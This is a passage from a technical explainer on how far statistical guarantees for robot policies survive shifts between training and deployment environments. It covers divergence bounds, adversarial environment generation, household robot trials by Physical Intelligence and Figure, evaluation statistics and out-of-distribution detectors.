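The loss is proportionally worst for the most reliable robots. A cap of 0.082 roughly triples a failure rate of 5.4%, but it multiplies a rate of 1 in 10,000 by about 190. Under that cap, a company that had run 30,000 trials without a failure could promise a failure rate of about 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 10,000.

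A cap of 0.5 or 1 is not extreme. If half the training homes were flats and the company sells its robots only to people in flats, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, even though no new kind of home appears. Removing half the homes can at most double the failure rate, so someone who knew that this was the only change could promise a failure rate of at most 10.8% for the 5.4% policy. If they knew only that the divergence was at most 0.69, they could promise no better than about 46%.

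No proof can improve these figures for a single policy that either succeeds or fails in each environment, because some test distribution within the cap has exactly the failure rate in the table. Tighter bounds require more information about the deployment environments. Once the cap reaches $\ln(1/c)$, about 2.9 for the 5.4% policy, the guarantee is empty because the policy could fail in every deployment environment.

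### One new kind of object

Suppose that no training kitchen had a glass table but one deployment kitchen in a thousand does. The divergence then contains the term $0.001\ln(0.001/0)$, which is infinite. No finite cap on the divergence holds, so the best guarantee is a failure rate of at most 100%.

If the other 999 kitchens still come from the training distribution, the glass tables can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate. The KL divergence is infinite anyway, because it depends on how many times more common something is than it was in training, and the glass tables never appeared in training. Extending a familiar range even slightly has the same effect. If the thickest test cylinders in the vehicle experiment had been 1.11 metres in radius instead of 1.10, the divergence would have been infinite, although the extra centimetre would hardly have mattered.

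Other measures stay finite. The theorem behind the robust bound covers a family of divergences that includes the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. The failure rate can rise by at most this distance, which is 0.001 in the glass-table example. But the distance can also reach its maximum of 1 when the change is harmless. If a new camera gives every image a slight tint that never occurred in training, the distance between the two distributions of images is 1, and the bound again guarantees nothing.

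### Why nobody knows the cap for a kitchen

Majumdar and colleagues knew the cap because they wrote down both distributions. The radii follow two beta distributions, a standard family of curves over a fixed range, and a formula gives the divergence between them. Nobody can write down even the training distribution for real kitchens.

Engineers could try to estimate the divergence from data. They might learn from a housing survey how many homes have glass tables, dim lamps or narrow worktops. But comparing a few features gives only a lower limit on the divergence, because homes can also differ in ways the survey leaves out. If the engineers instead run the robot in a large random sample of deployment kitchens, they no longer need a cap on the divergence, since the ordinary bound applies to those kitchens directly and gives a tighter limit. They can also start without a cap and test later whether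 a harmful shift has happened, as in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021).

A cap of unknown accuracy may still help to choose between policies. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, used one to decide which of many walking policies for a humanoid robot to try on the real machine. They acknowledged that the real-world distribution is unknown, chose the cap themselves, and ranked the policies by their worst average performance within it. They report that this ranking predicted laboratory performance better than the simulator's scores did. A badly chosen cap does less harm in a ranking than in a certificate, because the same cap applies to every policy.

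Khor and Weng also offer a proof that their ranking is at least as reliable as the simulator's. In its first step, they claim that moving to the worst case reduces the variance of the performance measure, which is not true in general. For a policy that either succeeds or fails, raising the failure rate from 5.4% to 17% nearly triples the variance. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

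Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) point out in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* that earlier robust reinforcement learning methods usually assume either a simulator or recorded data with broad coverage of the deployment environment. Their algorithm needs neither and learns from a single unknown training environment. It optimises for the worst case among environments within a set distance of the training one, measured by KL or a similar divergence, so someone still has to decide how large a shift to allow.

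### Measuring how far environments have moved

The Wasserstein distance avoids the infinity by measuring how far apart the environments themselves are. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) gives the example of objects that differ only in length. Lengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre are 1 metre from lengths spread evenly between 1 and 2 metres, and 2 metres from lengths spread evenly between 2 and 3 metres. The KL divergence is infinite in both comparisons. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of cylinder radii is 0.11 metres, and an extra centimetre at the top of the range would add less than a centimetre to it.

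If the distance is at most $\rho$, then

$$C_{D'}(\pi) \le C_D(\pi) + L\rho,$$

where $L$, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that the cost can change per unit of distance between environments. Suppose that the vehicle's crash rate, averaged over the random positions of the cylinders, rises by at most 50 percentage points per metre of radius. A shift of 0.11 metres then adds at most 5.5 points, which turns 5.4% into 10.9%, compared with 17% under the KL cap. The measured crash rates suggest an average slope of about half that, so 50 seems a cautious choice for this simulator.

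$L$ is hard to establish because it must hold for environments that nobody has tried. On any single course, the outcome jumps from success to crash when a cylinder becomes a millimetre too wide, so $L$ is infinite unless one averages over many courses or replaces crashes with a smoother cost. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between two kitchens. A glass table may have the same shape as a wooden one but be invisible to the depth camera. If the distance mainly reflects colour, as Ren and Majumdar warn, a policy can be robust over a large Wasserstein distance and still fail on an unfamiliar shape. The Wasserstein distance comes from the mathematical theory of optimal transport, and the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central question as which shifts to treat as plausible.

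*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, by Domagoj Herceg and Duarte Antunes, combines the Wasserstein distance with a PAC-Bayes bound. They object that the 2020 method adds the same penalty for every policy. This is true of its training formula but not of its final constraint, where the loss depends on the policy's failure rate. In their own bound, the penalty is $\rho$ times the controller's sensitivity, so training can lower the penalty by choosing a controller that reacts less strongly to disturbances.

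They tested the bound on a small simulated linear system with ten time steps and random disturbances. They then shifted the average disturbance within a chosen radius of 0.08, which was sizeable given that a typical disturbance sequence in the training data had a length of about 0.09. Under this shift, the ordinary bound failed at every sample size, while the robust bound held and the robust controller performed better. For a linear system, the sensitivity follows directly from the equations, but a neural network that steers an arm by camera has no comparable formula. The test also measured deviation and effort instead of a failure rate.

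The safety bound in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) depends on a similar assumption. The paper describes each environment with a short list of numbers, which the robot estimates after arriving. The bound is the safety limit met in training plus a Lipschitz constant multiplied by the estimation error, so it tightens as the robot collects real data. But the proof assumes that the policy is already safe for every possible list, including the one that describes the real environment, so it does not cover a vase that the list cannot represent.

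### Training on environments made to cause failures

Researchers can also search for environments that make a policy fail and then train on them. Ren and Majumdar's version uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an object into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Another network uses the same numbers to predict how poorly the policy will perform. The program changes the numbers to worsen the predicted performance, without moving too far from the original, and reconstructs a harder object, such as a mug with a smaller opening. It then adds the new objects to the training set, trains the policy on the enlarged set, and repeats the cycle 30 times.

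The method worked well on a real arm. Ren and Majumdar tested three policies for each training method on 40 common objects. Policies trained on the generated objects succeeded 95% to 97.5% of the time, compared with 90% for policies trained on randomly assembled shapes and 82.5% to 85% for policies trained without extra objects. The comparison is fair because every test used the same 40 objects, but the sample is small enough that the 95% confidence interval for a result of 39 out of 40 starts at about 87%.

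The improvement was smaller in a simulated task where a pendulum with a camera must swing itself upright by watching a mark on a backdrop. When the mark was closer to the centre than it had ever been in training, the method scored 0.43, against 0.36 for ordinary training. That was still only half its score of 0.86 on the training images. Ren and Majumdar's robust bound limits the cost that the second network predicts, not the cost the robot actually incurs. Using the predicted cost makes the mathematics workable because the predictor, unlike a real grasp, has a known Lipschitz constant.

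*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to three VLAs. The search adjusts 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera and the light, and the table's colour and shine. It looks for environments where the VLA usually fails but sometimes succeeds, and which differ from one another in how the VLA internally represents them. The VLA then trains on recordings of its own successes in those environments.

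One of the models, $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded in 98.4% of rollouts on ten standard simulated tasks but in only 38.0% on difficult environments held back from training. After the extra training, it reached 81.8% on the difficult environments and 95.6% on the standard tasks. Another model, $\pi_0$-FAST, improved only from 54.8% to 56.1% on the corresponding difficult set, while its success on the standard tasks dropped from 96.8% to 89.6%. Zhao and colleagues also report better results on a real arm, with 20 trials per task and policy. They counted a real-arm trial as a success if the gripper reached the rim of the correct bowl, whether or not the arm could have lifted the bowl.

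The held-back environments came from the same 25 numbers and the same kinds of search as the training ones, so the 81.8% doesn't cover a new object or a wet table. The search also discards any environment in which all four attempts fail, because there is no success to imitate. When Zhao and colleagues sampled the numbers evenly across their full ranges, $\pi_0$-FAST failed so consistently that 3,200 rollouts produced no usable environment. These results fit Khor and Weng's general conclusion that varied or deliberately difficult simulations can make a policy more robust but do not guarantee how it will perform in the real world.

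### Limiting or measuring the shift

Work in 2025 and 2026 has made more progress on shifts in the robot's own motion than on shifts in its surroundings. In *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026), a fast controller continually corrects for wind and modelling errors, which provably keeps the distribution of the robot's states within a known Wasserstein radius of the planned one. Engineers can therefore enforce this radius instead of guessing it. For the surroundings, however, the method estimates a radius from i.i.d. samples, which must come from the place where the robot will be used. The safety guarantee also holds only when the planner can find a permissible plan, and the paper leaves proof that it always can for future work.

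Related methods apply the same kind of controller to policies that imitate demonstrations. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) separates shifts caused by the policy's own small errors from those caused by disturbances and unknown physics, and handles each with a different layer. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, add safety constraints and demonstrate the combination on a drone that must avoid unsafe regions. A controller can counteract a gust that pushes a drone off course, but it can't change the fact that a table is made of glass.

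*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) estimates from data, with a stated confidence, how far a simulator's prediction can be from a real machine's motion for each state and command. Extending the estimate from sampled states to all states again relies on a Lipschitz constant.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) doesn't require a cap on the shift. A trusted older policy collects data where the robot will be used, and a statistical test reweights those recordings to estimate how a new policy, trained in simulation, would have performed there. Engineers can check the result after every new recording and stop as soon as the new policy passes. A poor simulator increases the amount of data needed but doesn't invalidate the test, which held up in three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators.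 The reweighting divides the new policy's probability of taking each action by the old policy's, which again means dividing by zero for any action the old policy never takes. The method therefore suits a company that already has a safe robot working in the homes where it wants to use the new policy.

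## Household robots trained in many homes and tested in new ones

Bounds that allow deployment homes to differ from training homes are weak. A company can reduce the difference by collecting data in so many homes that the next customer's kitchen contains nothing new. If a few hundred training homes had glass tables, a glass table in a customer's home is no longer a distribution shift, and the company does not need to bound a divergence that nobody can measure.

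Some leading makers of household robots train policies in many homes and test them in new ones, and this works better than worst-case calculations would suggest. Their tests give good evidence that success rates rise with the variety of the training data. The policies also do useful work in homes that supplied no training data, although the measured success rate depends on how strictly success is defined. A guarantee for another new home would require testing in many more homes and a better way of choosing them.

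### More environments, not more demonstrations

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how the variety of training environments and objects affects a policy's performance. The study included more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The gap between a policy's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Using these findings, four people collected enough data for two tasks in one afternoon, and the resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects.

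A power law means that the gap $g$ depends on the number of environments $N$ as

$$g(N) = a\,N^{-b}.$$

Each tenfold increase in $N$ then shrinks the gap by a constant factor. With $b = 0.3$, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times as many environments halve the gap. Reducing it from 10% to 1% takes about 2,150 times as many, so a team that started with 30 environments would need about 65,000. A team can therefore make early progress with relatively few environments, but needs far more to reach the reliability that a household product requires.

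Lin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each short task. Later researchers have studied long household jobs and trained single policies that can do many of them.

### About a hundred homes

In April 2025, the US start-up Physical Intelligence published π0.5, a VLA that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data included about 400 hours of such robots doing household jobs in about 100 homes. Other data came from fixed arms in many homes, various laboratory robots, and images and text on the web.

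The team tested π0.5 in three real homes that had supplied no training data, with ten trials per task. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. All three tasks were in the training data, so only the homes and the objects were new. Black and colleagues describe the robot as consistently successful but also list persistent problems. It struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. Its arm could block its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

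To separate the effect of variety from that of data quantity, the team trained versions of the policy on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version was trained on the same number of distinct samples. Average performance in mock kitchens and bedrooms generally rose with the number of locations.

The team then trained a comparison version on data from the test rooms, and the version trained in 104 other locations scored about as well. If the test rooms had still been outside the policy's training distribution, training in them should have helped noticeably. This result is therefore the paper's best evidence that broad training can bring a new home inside that distribution.

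However, the comparison can't rule out a moderate difference. The standard tests used 40 rollouts per policy, spread over four locations. If each rollout were scored as a success or failure, and both policies succeeded 80% of the time, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±17 percentage points. The graded scores used in the tests probably vary less than pass-or-fail scores, but four locations is still a small sample.

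Training in many homes also wasn't enough on its own. Two more versions of the policy were trained without the data from other robots and the web, one in the 104 locations and the other in the test rooms. Both performed significantly worse than the policy trained with the full recipe, even though one of them had practised in the test rooms and the full-recipe policy had not.

This result is useful to engineers but hard to turn into a formal guarantee, because much of π0.5's performance came from laboratory bench data and captioned photographs, which are not i.i.d. samples from any distribution of homes. A generalisation bound could at best count the 104 locations as samples, and would have to treat everything else as part of the prior.

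In a separate test, the robot had to pick out one named object from five. As the number of training locations increased, the robot succeeded more often with new examples of familiar kinds of object. Success also rose for unfamiliar kinds, such as a funnel or safety goggles, but more slowly. Removing the web data hurt performance mostly on the unfamiliar kinds and made no significant difference on the household tasks.

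### The successor, and the trouble with "unseen"

As of October 2026, the newest research model on Physical Intelligence's list of releases is π0.7, from April of that year. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained on a still broader mixture of data, including failed attempts, rollouts of earlier policies and videos of people doing chores. Labels record the speed and quality of each attempt. At test time the team asks for high speed and top quality, so the policy can learn from clumsy attempts without copying their clumsiness.

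When the team trained policies to fold laundry on progressively larger but lower-quality datasets, the policies trained with labels kept improving, while those trained without them could get worse. A company that gathers data from many homes will inevitably collect some poor data, so the labels remove one obstacle to training on a wide range of homes.

Ai and colleagues also tested the effect of variety while holding the quantity of data constant. They trained one policy without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first policy did much worse on short tasks for which the team had collected no data. The experiment varied tasks rather than homes, but its result is consistent with the scaling study of π0.5.

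To test π0.7 in unseen homes, the team gave the robot 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms. π0.7 followed considerably more of the instructions than its predecessors did. Variety in training has narrowed the gap between familiar and new conditions, but across the paper's experiments, success often exceeds 90% on tasks that were in the training data and lies between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

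It is also unclear how new a test task is, because, as Ai and colleagues write, such large datasets make it hard to determine what the policy has already seen. For example, they had no recordings of a robot loading an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that the practical benefit is the same whether or not a task is entirely new. That is right for someone who wants a new appliance to work, but someone who wants to bound the failure rate has a problem, because even the developers cannot measure how far the test distribution is from the training distribution.

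### Partial credit and finished jobs

Scores in these papers are hard to compare because they measure different things. In the π0.5 tests, the dish task gave one point for lifting each of four dishes and another for getting it into the sink. A robot that always left one dish on the counter would score 75% without finishing the job. The π0.7 test in unseen rooms scored each instruction separately. If a robot follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a sequence of six only 53% of the time.

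Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) describes how Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 policy in 30 homes in September 2026. The robot had to tidy 13 to 15 toys into a basket, fold towels with their corners within an inch of each other, or make a bed. It got no partial credit, and an attempt failed if a person intervened for safety. Figure fixed the grading rules in advance and, for each task, used the same version of the policy in all 30 homes.

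Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Its trials were scored by a much harder standard than those of π0.5 and π0.7, whose percentages are higher. A robot that deals correctly with each toy 96% of the time, independently, would clear a room of 14 toys in about 56% of attempts, but it would score 96% if it earned one point per toy.

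The customer cares about both figures. A living room with one toy left on the floor is nearly as good as a tidy one, so counting only fully completed jobs understates the robot's usefulness. But when the robot carries a full saucepan, one mistake in fourteen steps can ruin the job, so counting completed steps can overstate its usefulness.

Figure's comparison of two training methods is more informative than the 56% success rate alone. Both policies had the same design and were trained on the same recordings of the three tasks, made in other places. The policy that started from random weights succeeded in 9% of trials, while the one that started from weights trained on Index, Figure's large collection of human behaviour, succeeded in 56%. Luck cannot plausibly explain so large a gap, and because the policies were otherwise matched, pretraining is the likely cause. The result supports broad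 pretraining in general, but it cannot separate the effect of Index's variety from that of its size.

Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with its predecessor, Helix 02, which had trained on data from the site where it was tested. 凤凰网 reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task data, in homes that were not in its training data. This resembles the comparison between π0.5 and the version trained in its test rooms, but it is weaker evidence because the two Helix policies differ in more than where their data came from.

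Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that these are company numbers that have not been independently peer reviewed. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

### What thirty homes can support

If Figure spread its trials evenly, it ran 14 in each home. Trials in the same home are not independent samples. Statisticians handle this with a correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of two trials in one home, which gives an effective number of independent trials:

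$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{420}{1 + 13\rho}.$$

If homes make no difference, $\rho$ is 0, the effective number of trials is the full 420, and the 95% interval around 56% extends about 5 points either way. With $\rho = 0.2$, the effective number is 117 and the interval extends about 9 points either way. If each home either always works or always fails, $\rho$ is 1, the effective number is 30, and the interval extends about 18 points either way. A developer could make it possible to estimate $\rho$ by publishing the results for each home.

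The success rate was therefore moderately high in the homes tested, for any reasonable value of $\rho$. With 30 independently drawn homes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 28 points at 99% confidence, so Figure could guarantee only an average success rate of at least 29% in homes from the same source. Reducing the margin to 5 points would again take about 920 homes.

The homes would also have to be a random sample of the homes where customers live. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, another Chinese report, says that Figure rented the 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Homes on the rental market in one rich region may be tidier, newer or emptier than others. The beds and sofas belonged to the homes, but Figure selected the toys, towels and bedding. This helped Figure compare two policies fairly on the same objects, but it makes the result less representative.

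The way test homes are chosen can distort a robot's measured success rate more than chance does. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time in tidy homes and 40% of the time in cluttered ones, and 30% of all homes are cluttered. Its true success rate is 75%. If only 5% of the homes a company can get into are cluttered, because people with cluttered homes rarely invite strangers in, the measured rate will be close to 87.5%. Testing in ten times as many homes chosen the same way would reduce random error but would not correct this bias.

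The same bias affects training. Developers can collect data from volunteers, employees or large landlords. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units, a thousand times the number of homes used to train π0.5. The units should vary greatly in layout, but they all have the same owner and may share fittings, standards of maintenance and a type of tenant. A farmhouse kitchen with a wood stove would still be out-of-distribution, however many of Brookfield's flats contributed data.

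### Ten factors with five values

Even a random sample of homes misses many combinations of features. If ten factors, such as the light, the height of the worktop and the material of the table, can each take five values, there are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, possible combinations. A sample of a hundred homes would include at most a hundred of them.

That comparison is too pessimistic if the factors act separately. A policy that has worked in dim light in one home and at a high worktop in another may well work in a home with both. The risk depends on how many factors must combine to cause a failure. The table gives the expected share of such combinations that never occur in the training homes, assuming that all values are equally common and independent.

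| Factors that must coincide | 100 training homes | 1,000 training homes | 10,000 training homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 45% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 85% | 20% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 97% | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

A hundred homes include nearly all the pairs of features but only about half of the triples. This may help explain why π0.5 did so well after training in about a hundred homes, if most of its difficulties come from one or two features at a time. It also suggests that the remaining failures will come from combinations of three features. For example, a robot may handle a glass table well until low sun shines through it onto a transparent tumbler.

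Some features of homes are rarer than others, and a robot may have to train in many homes to encounter the rare ones. If there were 500 unusual features, each present in one home in a thousand, such as a particular type of child lock or a parrot that likes shiny objects, then after training in 100 random homes, the chance that the next home contains at least one feature absent from training would be about 36%. After 1,000 homes it would still be 17%. Most of these features would not stop a robot from folding towels, and pretraining on human behaviour covers many of them. But nobody has a list of them, so nobody can check which ones matter.

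The volume of data can grow much faster than the number of homes. According to 华尔街见闻, Figure says that Index gains about 35 minutes of human experience every second, the amount 2,100 people would produce by recording at once. If those people record in their own homes, each person's additional recordings will soon add little new information about homes, so the number of different homes would indicate coverage better than the number of hours.

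Businesses with a single site can avoid the problem by training on data from that site. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service through which companies fine-tune its latest models on their own recordings. The companies collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Almond, spent four days doing this before its robot could smooth the rough edges of small machine parts. The distribution shift is small as long as the workshop stays the same.

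A test on such a site can also support an ordinary guarantee if the company runs it after the last round of training. For a household robot, the equivalent would be to record demonstrations in every customer's home, but much of the purpose of a robot that works on arrival is to avoid that step.

### Which changes hurt most

Developers can plan their visits to homes better if they know which differences between environments are hardest for a policy to handle. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee, Xiao and Finn (2023) changed one factor at a time, both on a real arm and in a simulator with 19 tasks and 11 factors. New camera positions and new table textures were among the hardest changes, while new backgrounds were among the easiest. The order of difficulty was similar on the real arm and in the simulator.

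The two hardest factors, camera position and the table, call for different remedies. A manufacturer can bolt the camera to the robot to fix its position relative to the arm, although the view of the table still depends on where the robot stops. The manufacturer can't control the table, so money for varying the training environments is better spent on worktops than on wallpaper, at least for policies like the ones in the study.

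Xie and colleagues also found that most pairs of factors did not worsen each other's effects. If this holds for household robots, the upper rows of the table above matter more than the lower ones, and broad training will work well. The study is encouraging, but it used small policies and fairly simple tasks, so it doesn't prove that the same is true for a robot that has to make beds.

More recent tests apply the same idea to VLAs. They usually start from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated table-top tasks whose test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors, including the camera, the lighting, the layout and the robot's starting position. Modest changes to the camera or the starting position reduced success from 95% to below 30%. Changes in the wording of the instruction had little effect on many of the models, which sometimes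 ignored the instruction altogether.

In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues reported even larger drops. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks fell to 0% when the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings changed. Some kept reaching for the usual place after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object. The difficult environments that Zhao and colleagues generated in 2026 also caused large drops.

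These results are consistent with the tests in real homes, because developers had fine-tuned the VLAs on a narrow set of scenes, and narrow fine-tuning can teach even a broadly pretrained model to repeat memorised movements. The results show that a high score is weak evidence of robustness when the test scenes look like the training scenes. They are also a reason not to assume that a model is robust because it is a VLA, since the same family of models can be robust or brittle depending on its most recent training data.

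### The price of a careful test

The Toyota Research Institute pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of robot data, fine-tuned them for individual tasks, and compared them with specialists trained from scratch on one task each. The pretrained policies were generally more successful and more robust, and they learned new tasks with a third to a fifth of the data. The comparison took about 1,800 real rollouts and 47,000 simulated ones, which gives an idea of how much testing reliable comparisons require.

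At 50 rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition, 1,800 real rollouts cover only 36 combinations. Fifty rollouts are enough to find large differences, but distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 trials of each. All 1,800 rollouts would have been enough for only two such comparisons. The team also ran these rollouts at its own robot stations, where it didn't have to arrange home visits or work around residents.

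In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent and colleagues draw the strongest valid conclusion they can about a policy's performance from few rollouts. When each rollout either succeeds or fails, the method finds the lowest true success rate at which the observed result would still be plausible. For 45 successes in 50 rollouts, that limit is about 80% at 95% confidence, because a policy with a true success rate of 80% would do at least that well only about 5% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality would give a lower limit of only about 73%.

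They used such bounds to measure how well a policy on real hardware performed in new environments, and to compare two policies in out-of-distribution settings. The bounds remain valid there because they assume only that the test rollouts come from the same distribution as future rollouts, whatever environments the policy was trained in.

A developer who tests in rented flats therefore has a valid limit for rented flats. Training in many homes makes the robot more likely to work elsewhere too, but it doesn't prove that the limit holds there.

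### Simulated trials and real checks

Testing in simulation is cheaper than testing on real robots, and Toyota's team ran about 26 simulated rollouts for every real one. Researchers can also change one factor in a simulator and keep everything else exactly the same, which is nearly impossible in a real kitchen. But a success rate measured in simulation may be higher or lower than the real one by an unknown amount.

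*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* corrects for this with paired trials. The researchers run the policy in some real environments and in simulated copies of the same environments, and measure how far the simulator is off on average. They then run many more simulated trials and subtract the error. In the simplest version, the estimate of the real success rate is

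$$\hat p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - s_i),$$

where the first sum runs over $M$ simulated outcomes, and the second over $n$ pairs of a real outcome $y_i$ and its simulated counterpart $s_i$. If the simulator is ten points too optimistic, the second term is about minus ten points and cancels the error. The estimate is right on average even with a bad simulator, as long as the simulated trials and the pairs represent the same mix of environments.

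A bad simulator makes the estimate less precise. With the best weighting of the two sources and unlimited simulated trials, the variance is $1 - r^2$ times what the real trials alone would give, where $r$ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. Simulation therefore reduces the number of real trials needed by a fraction of about $r^2$. The published experiments, which tested two kinds of policy on a real arm with varied objects, needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials. Under this simple formula, that corresponds to a correlation between 0.45 and 0.5. A 90% reduction would take a correlation of about 0.95, so the simulator would have to predict the outcome of nearly every attempt.

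A 25% reduction would leave about 690 of the 920 homes. Each would also need a simulated copy with the right furniture, friction and lighting. Copying the scene around an arm at a fixed table takes modest effort, but copying a whole home could take longer than the real trial it is meant to support.

A learned world model avoids much of this work. It is a network, usually trained on video, that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action. The policy acts on the predicted images, and the network generates the next ones. A photograph of a kitchen can replace a hand-built copy, and an image editor can add a vase or change the table. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google's robotics team, used a video generator in this way to compare eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The world model predicted which versions would do better in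 ordinary and altered scenes, and which kinds of change would hurt performance most. The team ran more than 1,600 real trials to check these predictions.

A world model, like a guessed cap on the shift, is safer for ranking policies than for certifying one. It may also fail in the same situations as the policy if both learned from similar recordings. If neither was trained on glass tables, the model's video may show a cup landing safely on a surface that the real robot's depth camera cannot detect, and the simulated trial will count as a success. More simulated trials would repeat the mistake. Paired real and simulated trials can correct it only if some of the real homes have glass tables, so the developer still has to sample real homes from the places where customers will use the robot.

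## Mugs, bowls and wind: checking whether new environments match the old ones

A robot's failures in new environments can indicate whether those environments resemble the ones it was trained in. Suppose a certificate limits a policy's failure rate to 10% on the training distribution. If the policy then fails in six of the first ten new environments, either the developers had very bad luck or the new environments are harder than the old ones. Farid and colleagues turned this reasoning into a test with proven error rates in 2021 and extended it in 2023. They tried it on a robot arm that was trained on mugs and then had to pick up bowls, and on a drone flying in wind.

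### The certificate as an alarm threshold

Farid and colleagues use the term OOD more narrowly than most researchers do. They call new environments OOD only if the policy's expected cost there is higher than on the training distribution. New wallpaper that doesn't affect grasping therefore counts as within distribution, and so do easier rooms.

The test starts from a PAC-Bayes certificate for the single policy that the robot runs. The certificate gives an upper bound $\overline{C}$ on the policy's expected cost on the training distribution. The robot then makes one attempt in each of $n$ new environments, drawn independently from one source, and records its average cost $\hat C_n$.

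Their p-value detector calculates how likely such a bad average would be if the new environments were no harder than the old ones. When $\hat C_n$ is above $\overline{C}$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$p \le e^{-2n(\hat C_n - \overline{C})^2},$$

and the detector declares a shift if the right-hand side is at most 5%. Their interval detector computes a lower confidence limit for the cost in the new environments and declares a shift if that limit is above the certified one:

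$$\hat C_n - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} > \overline{C}.$$

Here $\delta'$ is the error allowance for the test trials. If it is 4% and the certificate's allowance is 1%, the detector raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

Both detectors can also declare the environments within distribution, which they do if the average cost is clearly below a lower limit that the same theory gives for the training cost. If the evidence is too weak for either conclusion, they return "unknown". Farid and colleagues prove that neither detector can declare both a match and a mismatch for the same trials. An "unknown" doesn't count as an error, so a detector that always returned it would have an error rate of zero despite being useless.

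The 5% in Farid and colleagues' theorem is a limit on how often environments without a harmful shift set off an alarm. They describe it as a limit on the chance that an alarm is false, but that chance can be much higher. Suppose one site in a hundred has a harmful shift, and the detector catches every one but also raises an alarm at 5% of the other sites. About five in six alarms would then be false.

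### Bowls, and mugs further from the centre

The arm's policy uses a depth image from an overhead camera to set the gripper's position and rotation. It was trained on 500 simulated mugs from ShapeNet, and its certificate gives a failure rate of at most 10%, with 99% confidence. A grasp succeeds if the arm lifts the object 10 centimetres without the gripper's palm touching it.

When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, both detectors flagged a shift after four bowls in simulation and three on a real arm. Neither flagged one for mugs from the training distribution. This was a clear shift, since the policy had learned to grasp only mugs.

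A second experiment kept the mugs but changed where they were placed. In training, each mug stood somewhere in a square 10 centimetres wide. Farid and colleagues widened the square in steps of 10 centimetres, with ten mugs per test. The failure rate rose with the width, and the detectors flagged a shift from 40 centimetres in simulation and at 50 centimetres on the real arm.

The policy may become much worse before either detector raises an alarm. With ten trials and a limit of 10%, the p-value detector needs five failures to raise an alarm and the interval detector needs six, although a policy at the limit would average only one. If the failure rate had tripled to 30%, the p-value detector would raise an alarm in about 15% of such tests and the interval detector in about 5%. An exact calculation for trials that either succeed or fail would need only four failures, but Hoeffding's inequality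 also covers costs between 0 and 1, such as those in the drone experiment.

### Wind that a depth image does not show

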